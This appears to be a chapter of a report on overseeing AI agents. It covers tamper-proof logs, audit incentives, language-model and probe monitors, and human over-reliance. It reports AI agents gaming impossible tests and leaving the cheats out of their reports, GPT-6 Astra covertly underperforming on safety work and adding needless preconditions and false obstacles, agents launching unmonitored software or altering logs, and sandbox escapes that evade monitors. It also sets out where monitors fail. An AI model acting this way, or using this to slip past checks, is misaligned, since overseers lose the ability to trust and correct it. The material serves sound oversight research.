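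Another experiment was much more encouraging. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, because at least one test contradicted the task description, so any pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required. Ghosh then asked for a final report covering what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and all 55 reports disclosed the cheat.

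Before that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases. They had mostly written no visible text, so the report was missing rather than misleading. But an operator whose software accepts finished work without asking for an explanation would not have heard about it.

Other models disclosed less. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small tasks of a similar kind and required a report with each. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of their attempts. Their reports clearly disclosed the conflict between the test and the task description only 27% of the time, although their reasoning identified it 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers only described workplace dilemmas and asked what it would do.

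The models and instructions differed between these studies, so it's hard to say why Ghosh found so much more candour. Ghosh's perfect score covers only one company's models, on tasks where the cheat was in a short file that the user could read. AISI's models had sometimes broken explicit rules, which would have been more awkward to admit. An agent that readily admits to a programming trick may not admit to exceeding its permissions.

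Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because if it admits to something, the operator doesn't have to search for it. The hotel employee could ask which tests the agent had deleted, skipped or changed. If the agent answered "none", the employee would still need to check.

Newer models don't necessarily report their work better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release partly because the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done. The GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI did release in November, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted by Zvi.

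### Doing less without saying so

An agent can also mislead its operator without breaking any rule, by doing a poor job and presenting it as a full effort. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing this on safety research. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI first noticed in August. Staff complained that Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported technical obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

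To test for the problem, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks on technically identical code. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the job the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

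OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what accounted for Astra's gap of six percentage points:

- Without open refusals, the gap was 5 points.
- Without runs in which the reasoning stated a decision to hold back, it was 4.7 points.
- Without runs in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, it was 0.75 points.

For most of the shortfall, then, Astra never wrote down a decision that a reader could have found. Ethical doubt seems connected to the problem, but the last step doesn't prove that doubt caused it, because the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways.

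Sometimes the omission was deliberate. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In employees' everyday coding work, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests for capabilities research. These figures are probably minimums, since most of the gap in the experiment occurred without any such decision stated in Astra's reasoning.

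OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. It thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask for things that resemble misuse, such as training a model to evade monitors. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI also found that, in certain tests, one of the automated graders used in training had scored silent underperformance higher than an open refusal or complete work. It couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

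Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions from researchers. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thought the model was simply uncomfortable with some of the work. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Telling the user matters more to an operator than the model's motive does. An operator who knows the model is refusing can explain the purpose of the work or use a different model, but one who doesn't know may conclude that the research idea doesn't work.

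Even a complete action log would be of limited use here, because it wouldn't show work the agent didn't attempt. The researcher with the stalled project found the problem by giving the job to another model, which is probably the most practical check. An operator could also occasionally include a task with a known solution and see whether the agent finds it.

### Keeping the record out of reach

If an agent deletes, changes or sends something, the operator can use a log to detect a false report about it, provided the agent can't edit the log. With wide enough permissions, the hotel agent could remove the entry for the deleted test, and the employee would then be checking the agent's report against a log the agent had altered.

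Ghosh's experiment used a safer arrangement:

1. The agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no network connection.
2. A program outside the sandbox records every tool call and signs it, using a secret key that the agent can't reach. Anyone who later alters an entry can't produce a matching signature.
3. After the agent stops, the outside computer copies its files and runs the tests on the copy, including some that the agent never saw.

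In the hotel case, the third step would be to run the original 212 tests from a copy the agent couldn't change. The double-booking test would then fail, whatever the agent had reported.

To show what the signed log adds, Ghosh ran a scripted demonstration in which a program rewrote the transcript stored on the agent's side. A simple keyword checker that read the transcript missed two tool calls that the signed log still contained. Sonnet never edited its own transcript in the 40 runs where Ghosh gave it the opportunity. But Gans and Holden (2026) recount in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face developed ways to make a record of commands appear to show different actions.

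People can alter logs too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through the example of an agent that checks a company's purchase orders against its invoices. In the weakest arrangement, the agent reviews its work using its own account of what it did. In the strongest, an outside firm repeats the checks with another vendor's model and a conventional program, and the log has a mathematical seal that breaks if anyone rewrites an entry. The seal would expose later edits by an employee as well as by the agent. These conclusions about what each arrangement could detect come from reasoning, not an experiment.

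A secure log still needs a reader who understands it. Ghosh's fixed rules for finding cheating in the signed record and other evidence from outside the sandbox caught 27 of the 55 cheats. A language model caught all 55 from the full record. It also caught all 55 from the final reports alone, because the agents had confessed in them. Without those confessions, it would have had much less evidence. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record as evidence, but that the record can't replace the judge.

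The log also has to cover any software the agent launches. OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. The agent itself was still monitored, but even a perfect log of its commands would show only the launch, not what the software did afterward.

Finally, the log has to show what the operator allowed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that companies offering agents set money aside to pay users who can prove from a log that an agent broke a stated rule. On existing agents, the method detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Detection is difficult partly because users often give permission in ordinary conversation, which a program can't easily check. When the agents also recorded permissions and security-relevant actions in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8%.

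Such a format might have helped on October 6. Astra could soften "never disable the monitor" because the order was a sentence it could rephrase for the subagent. A field reading "may change monitoring: no" would be harder to soften. But the harness should fill the field from the operator's instructions, because an agent that misreads an instruction would record it wrongly.

### When do audits deter?

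A good log helps an operator find out what happened. Gans and Holden, two economists, ask when such a log will also change what agents do. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it takes the unauthorised one, decides how much effort to put into hiding it. The provider, which sets the agent's training objective, audits some jobs at random and penalises the violations it finds. The penalty is a lower score in training, so the provider can make it as large as it likes.

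In simplified form, the agent has no incentive to break the rules when

*p* × *s* × *F* > *b*

where *p* is the probability of an audit, *s* is the chance that the evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it, *F* is the penalty, and *b* is the benefit of the violation compared with behaving properly. In the full model, hiding evidence has a cost, which reduces the benefit, and the inequality has to hold for whichever amount of hiding suits the agent best.

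Suppose the hotel agent gains 10 points by deleting the test and reporting success, and loses 100 if an auditor finds out. It can easily edit its own log, so the evidence survives only 5% of the time.

| Jobs audited | Evidence survives | Expected penalty | Enough to outweigh a benefit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1 | No |
| 100% | 5% | 5 | No |
| 20% | 90% | 18 | Yes |
| 12% | 90% | 10.8 | Yes |

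Moving the log out of this agent's reach would deter it, even if the auditor then checked only about one job in eight. Auditing every job would not deter it while the log stayed within its reach.

The provider could also raise the penalty. With 20% of jobs audited and evidence surviving 5% of the time, any penalty above 1,000 points would be enough. But if the evidence never survives, the expected penalty is zero no matter how large the penalty is. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when an agent can erase the evidence and still gain overall, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type of agent.

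Rare audits with enormous penalties also work poorly if an agent can find out in advance whether a job will be audited, because it can behave well on the audited jobs and cheat on the rest. A harsher penalty gives the agent more reason to find out, so below a certain audit rate, raising the penalty stops helping.

More audits can also make the remaining violations harder to catch. Suppose a different agent gains 30 points from a violation and can give up 15 to cut the chance that evidence survives from 90% to 30%. The penalty is still 100. If the provider audits 20% of jobs, the agent has no reason to hide the evidence, because it expects to lose 18 points without hiding and 21 with it. If the provider audits 40%, hiding reduces the expected loss from 36 to 27, so the agent can still come out 3 points ahead by committing the violation and hiding the evidence. The share of this agent's violations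 that the provider catches then falls from 18% to 12%. A drop in detected violations could therefore mean that agents are committing fewer violations or that they are hiding more of the evidence.

Gans and Holden use the model to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by an OpenAI model. The scoring program gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing at most the credit for that exercise. An agent that stopped got no credit either, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the penalty was too small, and the scoring method was worth discovering because the provider had fixed it in advance.

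This suggests giving agents credit for stopping. If the hotel agent could earn 6 of its 10 points by reporting that one test fails, the benefit of hiding the failure would drop to 4 points, and much weaker audits would be enough.

Gans and Holden's model is theoretical, and Market Business News points out that they did not test their proposed controls in a working company network. In the model, agents weigh penalties against benefits. The agents in OpenAI's October incidents may instead have misread their instructions, and no penalty would deter an agent that thinks it is doing what the operator wants.

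Experiments with warnings give the theory mixed support. Ghosh gave Sonnet the same 60 impossible tasks under several conditions. It cheated on 22 with no warning, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when told that a person would review the work. A plain instruction not to write code for specific tests reduced the number to 1. Ozer and Nti found no reliable effect from a notice that a human auditor would review every change. But when they added a sentence saying that the task description takes priority over a conflicting test, there was no cheating in any of the 280 attempts.

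In both studies, a clear rule worked better than a warning about oversight. The hotel can't change how the developer scores its models, but it can tell the agent not to delete tests and to report any that fail. It can also keep the log and a copy of the 212 tests on a machine where the agent doesn't have write permission.

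## Can another machine read what a person cannot?

Even if the hotel keeps the log where the agent can't change it, somebody still has to read 900 entries for every job. OpenAI gives this kind of work to an AI model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors when they train, test and deploy models.

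### From transcript to alert

As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, a monitor can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. When the monitor is a language model, the process usually works like this:

1. A program gives the monitor the operator's request, all or part of the agent's record, and a description of what counts as a problem.
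2. The monitor returns a suspicion score or a severity level, often with a short explanation.
3. The program compares the result with a threshold. Above the threshold, it stops the agent or sends the session to a person. Below it, the session normally goes no further.

The hotel might tell its monitor to flag any deletion the employee didn't request. Suppose the monitor gives the deleted test a score of 7 out of 10. The IT department gets an alert if the threshold is 6 but not if it is 8.

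The choice of threshold can greatly change the workload. OpenAI's monitor grades behaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, only 34 of the 54,218 runs reached level 3, but another 13.62%, or about 7,400, were at level 1 or 2. A small team could read 34 transcripts in a couple of days, but 7,400 would take more than a year. The hotel agent's report might well be graded level 1 or 2, since OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehaviour.

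A monitor that reads the transcript after the agent has finished doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the agent from doing damage. That may be acceptable if the agent deletes a test, which the hotel can restore before the first double booking. If the agent might delete the guest database, the hotel would want a monitor that checks each command before it runs, even though every check adds a delay.

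### Does it help to read the reasoning?

Designers also have to decide how much of the record to give the monitor. OpenAI compares a monitor that reads the chain of thought, one that reads the actions and final answers, and a full-context monitor that reads all of these. All three also receive the operator's request. In practice, OpenAI uses the full-context version to monitor Astra.

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to find out what each kind of access is worth. In every evaluation, an agent does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the agent did. The researchers already know the right answer. They get it in one of three ways:

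- They change something in the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the result.
- They choose a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and ask which one the agent used.
- They choose a task where they can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a programming exercise, and ask the monitor to predict it.

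OpenAI calculates the score the same way Yong and colleagues do. A monitor that caught 81% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent runs would score 0.81 × 0.99, or about 0.80.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. One exception was a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer made better monitors, and longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could see the agent's chain of thought.

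In preliminary tests, OpenAI also asked the agent a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the reasoning the agent wrote in reply. This helped, especially when the agent had reasoned little the first time. Giving the monitor only the agent's answer helped less. A developer could use this method on selected sessions, which would cost much less than questioning every agent.

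Each evaluation covers only one kind of behaviour, and the agents were 2025 models that may have recognised they were being tested. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with Astra in September 2026, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, reading the reasoning still helped substantially on average. But the benefit seems to be shrinking. Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone, but harder to monitor from its reasoning and generally harder from the full record.

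Reading an agent's reasoning can also cause false alarms. In one set of programming tasks, the monitor treated some of Sol's innocent runs as suspicious because the chain of thought contained shortcuts that Sol had tried and then reversed. An agent at the hotel that considered deleting the test and decided against it might look guilty for the same reason.

### When more text made the monitor worse

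A result from November 2026 goes against most of this. In a security simulation run by the UK's AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra had to find violations in the records of GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that it missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records in the comparison or a reason the monitor got worse. If both percentages come from the same set of records, that set could be as small as 37, with 7 violations missed in one condition and 19 in the other. Even with 37 records, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the true difference could plausibly be between about 12 and 53 percentage points. The uncertainty would be greater if the records came from only a few scenarios.

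An agent's reasoning may persuade the monitor that reads it. *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, a study from the research group Aether, tested monitors on agents that had been given a hidden side task along with their main task. The monitors often did better with less text, and a filtered selection of the record worked best in seven of eight combinations of monitor and test. The transcripts showed that agents were often quite open about the side task. The monitors took this openness as a sign that the user had asked for the side task, even though the text they received included the user's actual instructions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

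The same thing could happen at the hotel. A monitor that reads "this test is obsolete, so I will remove it" may treat the deletion that follows as routine cleanup. If the monitor saw only the deletion, it could compare it only with the employee's request, which didn't mention removing tests.

However, the Aether study used much weaker monitors, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the stronger ones benefited less from filtering, so it is less certain that persuasion explains a failure by GPT-6.2 Astra. Length is another possible explanation, because signs of trouble are harder to find in a long chain of thought. This seems less likely here, since GPT-6 Astra tends to write little reasoning.

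The extra context may also have raised the monitor's threshold for flagging anything. That would have reduced false alarms too, and it would explain part of the apparent decline. Exame's account gives no false-alarm rates, so this remains possible. If innocent sessions set off as many alerts as before, the reasoning only made the monitor worse.

### What to do with the reasoning

Seeing the reasoning can still help a monitor. In the Aether study, the monitor that saw only actions was the worst option in five of the eight combinations and never the best. Exame also mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone had not.

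AISI's recent tests show how much an actions-only monitor can miss. The researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox. In the most weakly protected one, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in detection will reverse by itself.

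Aether's method filters the record in two steps. One model reads everything and picks out the suspicious passages. A second model then judges those passages and is given only the agent's task as context, so it sees much less of the agent's justification. In one set of programming tests, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, with false alarms held at 1%. The first model does most of the reading, so it can be a cheap one. But in a set of longer tasks, it often classified the side task as innocent and left out the most incriminating passages. Aether doesn't yet recommend the method for practical use.

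A simpler option is to run an actions-only monitor and a full-context monitor separately and raise an alert if either flags the session. In AISI's simulation, the actions-only monitor caught 81% of the violations by itself, so the pair would have missed at most 19%. The pair would raise more false alarms than either monitor alone, and the developer would have to pay to run both.

Zvi is more pessimistic. He accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning to soon have little value where it matters most. The average results don't yet support a conclusion that strong. Still, OpenAI's production monitor for Astra has access to the same kinds of evidence as the monitor that missed 51%, so the company has good reason to find out what went wrong.

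### Shared blind spots

AISI points to another risk in using GPT-6.2 Astra to watch GPT-6 Astra. Models from the same family may fail on the same cases, because they have learned similar things in similar ways. If GPT-6 Astra doesn't identify deleting a test as wrong, GPT-6.2 Astra may not either.

If two monitors each miss 19 of 100 violations and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only about four of the same violations (0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036). If they miss the same 19, the second monitor adds cost without catching anything more. A developer can measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same known violations and counting those that neither flags. Taylor recommends research of this kind to learn which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

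But shared blind spots can't fully explain the difference between 19% and 51%. The agent and the monitor were equally closely related in both conditions, and only the amount of text changed. For their relationship to explain the difference, it would have to matter more when the monitor reads reasoning, perhaps because a model finds an argument convincing if it resembles one it would write. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack hints at this, since GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading.

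The obvious test would be to give the same reasoning to another company's model, but AISI could not do that while OpenAI restricted it to using OpenAI models. According to Exame, AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Another company's monitor might miss some of the same violations, but the test would allow someone to count them.

### A million sessions

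Because serious misbehaviour is rare, almost all of a good monitor's alerts can be false. Suppose a company's agents complete one million sessions, and 100 of them contain a serious violation. The monitor catches 81% of the violations, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when reading actions alone, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of the innocent sessions. It would then raise 81 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

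- True alerts: 100 × 0.81 = 81
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Total: 10,080

So about 0.8% of the alerts, or one in 124, flag a real violation. The monitor would still get an excellent-looking score of about 0.80 on OpenAI's measure, because that measure doesn't depend on how rare violations are.

The same monitor would seem far more precise in a laboratory, so a company that bought it based on a laboratory test would overestimate how many of its alerts would be real in use. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each, for a total of 2,375 runs, and used a language-model monitor and manual review. If one run in ten involved cheating, a monitor with these rates would raise about 192 true alerts and 21 false ones, so 90% of its alerts would be real.

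Most alerts from the million sessions are false alarms, and reviewing them all takes a lot of work. At ten minutes per alert, 10,080 alerts take 1,680 hours, or about a year for one full-time employee. A reviewer who handles 48 a day will see a real violation roughly every two and a half days. One who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right 99.2% of the time, so a manager can't judge reviewers by how often they are right. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they recognise nine of every ten real violations among the alerts, the company finds 73 of the original 100.

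The company can move the threshold, but doing so always involves a trade-off. The first and last rows of this table illustrate it with invented rates.

| Violations caught | Innocent sessions flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50,090 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 81% | 1% | 10,080 | 0.8% | 19 |
| 60% | 0.1% | about 1,060 | 5.7% | 40 |

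OpenAI's first monitor for its internal coding agents sent fewer than one session in 10,000 to people, so OpenAI must have chosen a much stricter setting than any of these.

A second automated check can reduce the number of alerts people have to review. The investigating agents in OpenAI's current system do this. Suppose another model rereads all 10,080 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 73 real and 500 false alerts remain, so roughly one in eight is real, and one person could review them in about 12 working days. But this works only if the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If it rejects only half of the false alerts, people still have to read about 5,000.

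An alert is also more helpful if it points to the exact log entry. The hotel's reviewer could judge the deletion in a minute from entry 640 and the employee's request, but might need half an hour to find that entry in the full record.

### Reading activations

All of these monitors read text, most of it from the agent. AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* calls this black-box monitoring, because it relies on a model's external behaviour, including its chain of thought. White-box methods look at the activations inside the network.

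The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe. It takes the activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ from one point in the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights and *b* is a constant that shifts the result up or down. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a large positive sum into a number near 1 and a large negative sum into a number near 0. The output *p* is the probe's estimated probability that the property is present.

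A real network has thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the activations are 2.0 and −0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 2.0, and the constant is −1. The sum is 3.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the estimate is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. If the first activation were 0.2 instead of 2.0, the sum would be −1.7 and the estimate would fall to about 0.15.

To train a probe, researchers follow four steps:

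1. They collect examples with and without the property, such as sessions in which an agent did or didn't deceive its user, and label them 1 or 0.
2. They run the model on each example and save the activations at a chosen layer.
3. They adjust the weights and the constant so that the estimates match the labels as closely as possible. For an example labelled 1, the penalty is −ln(*p*), so an estimate of 0.73 costs 0.31 and an estimate of 0.15 costs about 1.9.
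4. They test the probe on examples that they didn't use in training.

None of this changes the model. A trained probe adds very little computation, because it needs only one multiplication per activation and the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. Even if the hotel agent called the test obsolete or wrote no reasoning, its activations might still contain a pattern typical of agents that remove a check to pass it. This makes probes attractive for models like Astra, whose chains of thought are sometimes empty.

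Probes depend on their training examples. Researchers need cases in which they know a model was deceptive, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct a model to lie. The resulting probe may detect the instruction or the subject of the conversation, and miss deception that arises in another way. Further training of the model can also change how it represents a concept, so an existing probe may need retraining. Taylor lists this among the things researchers should measure.

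The base-rate problem also applies here, and can be worse because a probe that runs on every token can raise a false alarm on each one. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens, an innocent session of 50,000 tokens would produce five false alarms on average. Developers therefore need to combine the probe's estimates over a longer stretch of tokens before comparing the result with a threshold.

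### How far probes have got

Taylor reports that linear probes are starting to appear in production, citing Kramár and colleagues (2026). OpenAI was still studying activation monitoring in September, but by October it was using probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. Probes make sense as the first layer because they are cheap enough to run on everything, while language models cost too much to run repeatedly on every session.

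Research results are mixed. AISI's white-box team has focused on sandbagging, which is hard to detect from actions alone. In its experiments, summarised in the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents*, deception probes performed well at first, while a language model reading the text did worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also got worse in later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, which are the conditions in which a developer would most need them.

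*Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes a project to detect warning signs before an agent acts, using open-weight models from the gpt-oss and Gemma families and data on agents' tool use. Some of the features that helped predict risky tool calls related to passwords, authentication and account access. A system could use such signals to decide whether to allow a command, hold it for review or block it. But an agent resetting a password at the user's request would presumably produce similar signals, so the probe may partly be detecting the topic rather than the danger. The post presents probes as an addition to existing monitoring, and doesn't suggest that they would have flagged the incident in which a model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests.

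AISI reached a similar judgement in its May 2026 report on oversight, which drew on 25 expert interviews. It called white-box methods a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are the most developed of these methods, while researchers still use the more advanced ones experimentally, mainly to audit models. Taylor and colleagues report that by December many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. They add that AISI still judged that other methods could not fully replace visible reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that interpretability methods could one day match or exceed the monitoring of reasoning but don't yet do so. Until they do, it advises developers to prefer designs in which a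 model has to write down long chains of reasoning.

Access is another obstacle, because a probe needs the model's activations. The hotel could run a probe on an open-weight model but would have to rely on the developer for a commercial model. If the developer's probe returned 0.93 for the session with the deleted test, a reviewer would still have to read the log and the reasoning to find out which action was wrong and why the agent took it.

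## How does easy access turn into over-reliance?

Even with a good alert, the hotel's reviewer still has to read a log, and there is nearly always a quicker way to finish the job. Shortcut access is a fast route to an agent's functions or conclusions that lets the operator skip checking them separately. It can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting the agent's output or actions more often than its accuracy warrants.

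Easy access doesn't have to lead to over-reliance. If an agent is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, checking everything wastes time. But an operator who checks less can miss the errors that would show that checking less is no longer safe.

### Four shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is to read the agent's summary instead of the evidence. The hotel employee read two sentences rather than 900 log entries and probably saved an hour or more.

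Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but a user who tires of approving each request can tell it to always allow a certain kind of command. This standing permission may cover far more than the request that prompted it. In the ordinary permission system that *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) used for comparison, "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. With such a system, an employee who wanted to let the agent delete one temporary file might have let it delete any file, including a test.

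An operator can also call the agent's functions directly, bypassing the screen where the usual checks appear. The hotel's IT department might write a script that starts the agent at 3 a.m. to update room rates. Claude Code has a mode for this kind of use, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it has no interface for asking a person anything. Nobody has to work overnight, but nobody sees a plan before the agent starts or is asked for approval while it runs.

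Finally, the agent's own explanation can influence how a reviewer sees the work. If the hotel agent had submitted its changes with a note saying "removed one obsolete test", a colleague in IT would have read the deletion with that description in mind. Starting with the note is sensible because it's the fastest way to find out what the changes are for.

People have good reasons for all of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who said that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

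### How less checking makes an agent look better

Suppose the hotel chain gives an agent 1,000 small jobs a month, such as changing room rates, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors a month. An employee who inspects a faulty job notices the error 60% of the time.

1. In January the employee checks every job and finds 12 of the 20 errors. The other 988 checks turn up nothing.
2. The manager decides that this is too much work for 12 errors and has the employee check a fifth of the jobs instead. In February those 200 jobs contain four errors on average, and the employee finds 2.4 of them.
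3. The manager sees two or three errors where there used to be 12. The agent now looks five times as reliable, though nothing about it has changed.
4. Since the agent seems to have improved, the manager cuts the checks to a fifth again.

| Month | Jobs checked | Errors found, on average | Errors found as a share of all jobs | Errors missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 8 |
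| February | 200 | 2.4 | 0.24% | 17.6 |
| March | 40 | 0.48 | 0.05% | 19.5 |

In March there is about a 62% chance that the employee finds no errors. After a month with no reported errors, a manager will probably not ask for more checks.

The illusion comes from comparing the errors found with all 1,000 jobs. Dividing the errors by the number of jobs checked gives a rate of 1.2% every month, which at least shows that the agent hasn't improved. But an operator who works from memory won't do this calculation and will only notice that they are finding fewer problems.

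The calculation also fails if the employee's attention slips. Suppose the employee still opens all 1,000 jobs but starts to skim and notices only 30% of the errors. The count falls to six, and the error rate appears to have halved even with the right denominator. Nobody can tell from the employee's figures whether the agent got better or the checking got worse unless they know how many errors there were to find.

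Cutting the checks may still have been the right decision. At ten minutes each, the 800 checks the manager dropped in February would have taken 133 hours and caught 9.6 errors, or about 14 hours of work per error. That is too much work to catch a misspelt room description, but it might be worthwhile if the errors lead the hotel to sell rooms twice. The manager was wrong to treat the lower count as a reason for the next cut.

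An error that shows up without anyone checking for it can interrupt this process, but how soon that happens depends on the work. A guest who pays the wrong rate may complain the same day. The missing double-booking test may cause no trouble until two people reserve the last room at the same moment in August, and by then people may not connect the problem with the agent.

### Complacency and automation bias

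In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named several parts of this problem as it appeared in earlier kinds of automation. They called over-reliance "misuse" and warned that it can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. They called neglecting helpful automation "disuse" and blamed much of it on false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rarely the problem occurs. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect human performance, and leave the operator with whatever remains. The hotel employee has this kind of job, and now reads a report about moving the booking service instead of moving it.

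Parasuraman and Riley found it hard to predict who would use automation and when, partly because people differ so much. The same seems true of agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. One developer may let an agent test software alone while a colleague checks every step of the same task.

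*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two forms of over-reliance. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should. It occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The review found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias means letting a system's advice replace one's own search for information. It produces errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the system didn't flag a problem, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice.

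The hotel employee could have made all of these mistakes in one afternoon. Leaving the log unopened while answering guests' emails would be complacency. Not looking for missing tests because the report listed none would be an error of omission, and launching the service because the agent said it was ready would be an error of commission.

This research concerned older systems, but people now use agents largely so that they can do something else in the meantime, which creates the conditions that produce complacency.

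### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the best current evidence on approval habits, because they ask for permission often and many people use them every day. Anthropic's article on auto mode reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and says that many users set up blanket permissions for convenience. A careful reader would also accept about 93% of requests if about that many were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove inattention.

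Users' reports about themselves are more telling. Of the 107 people who answered questions on permissions for Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people may be reluctant to admit. Of the 16 people who tested the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

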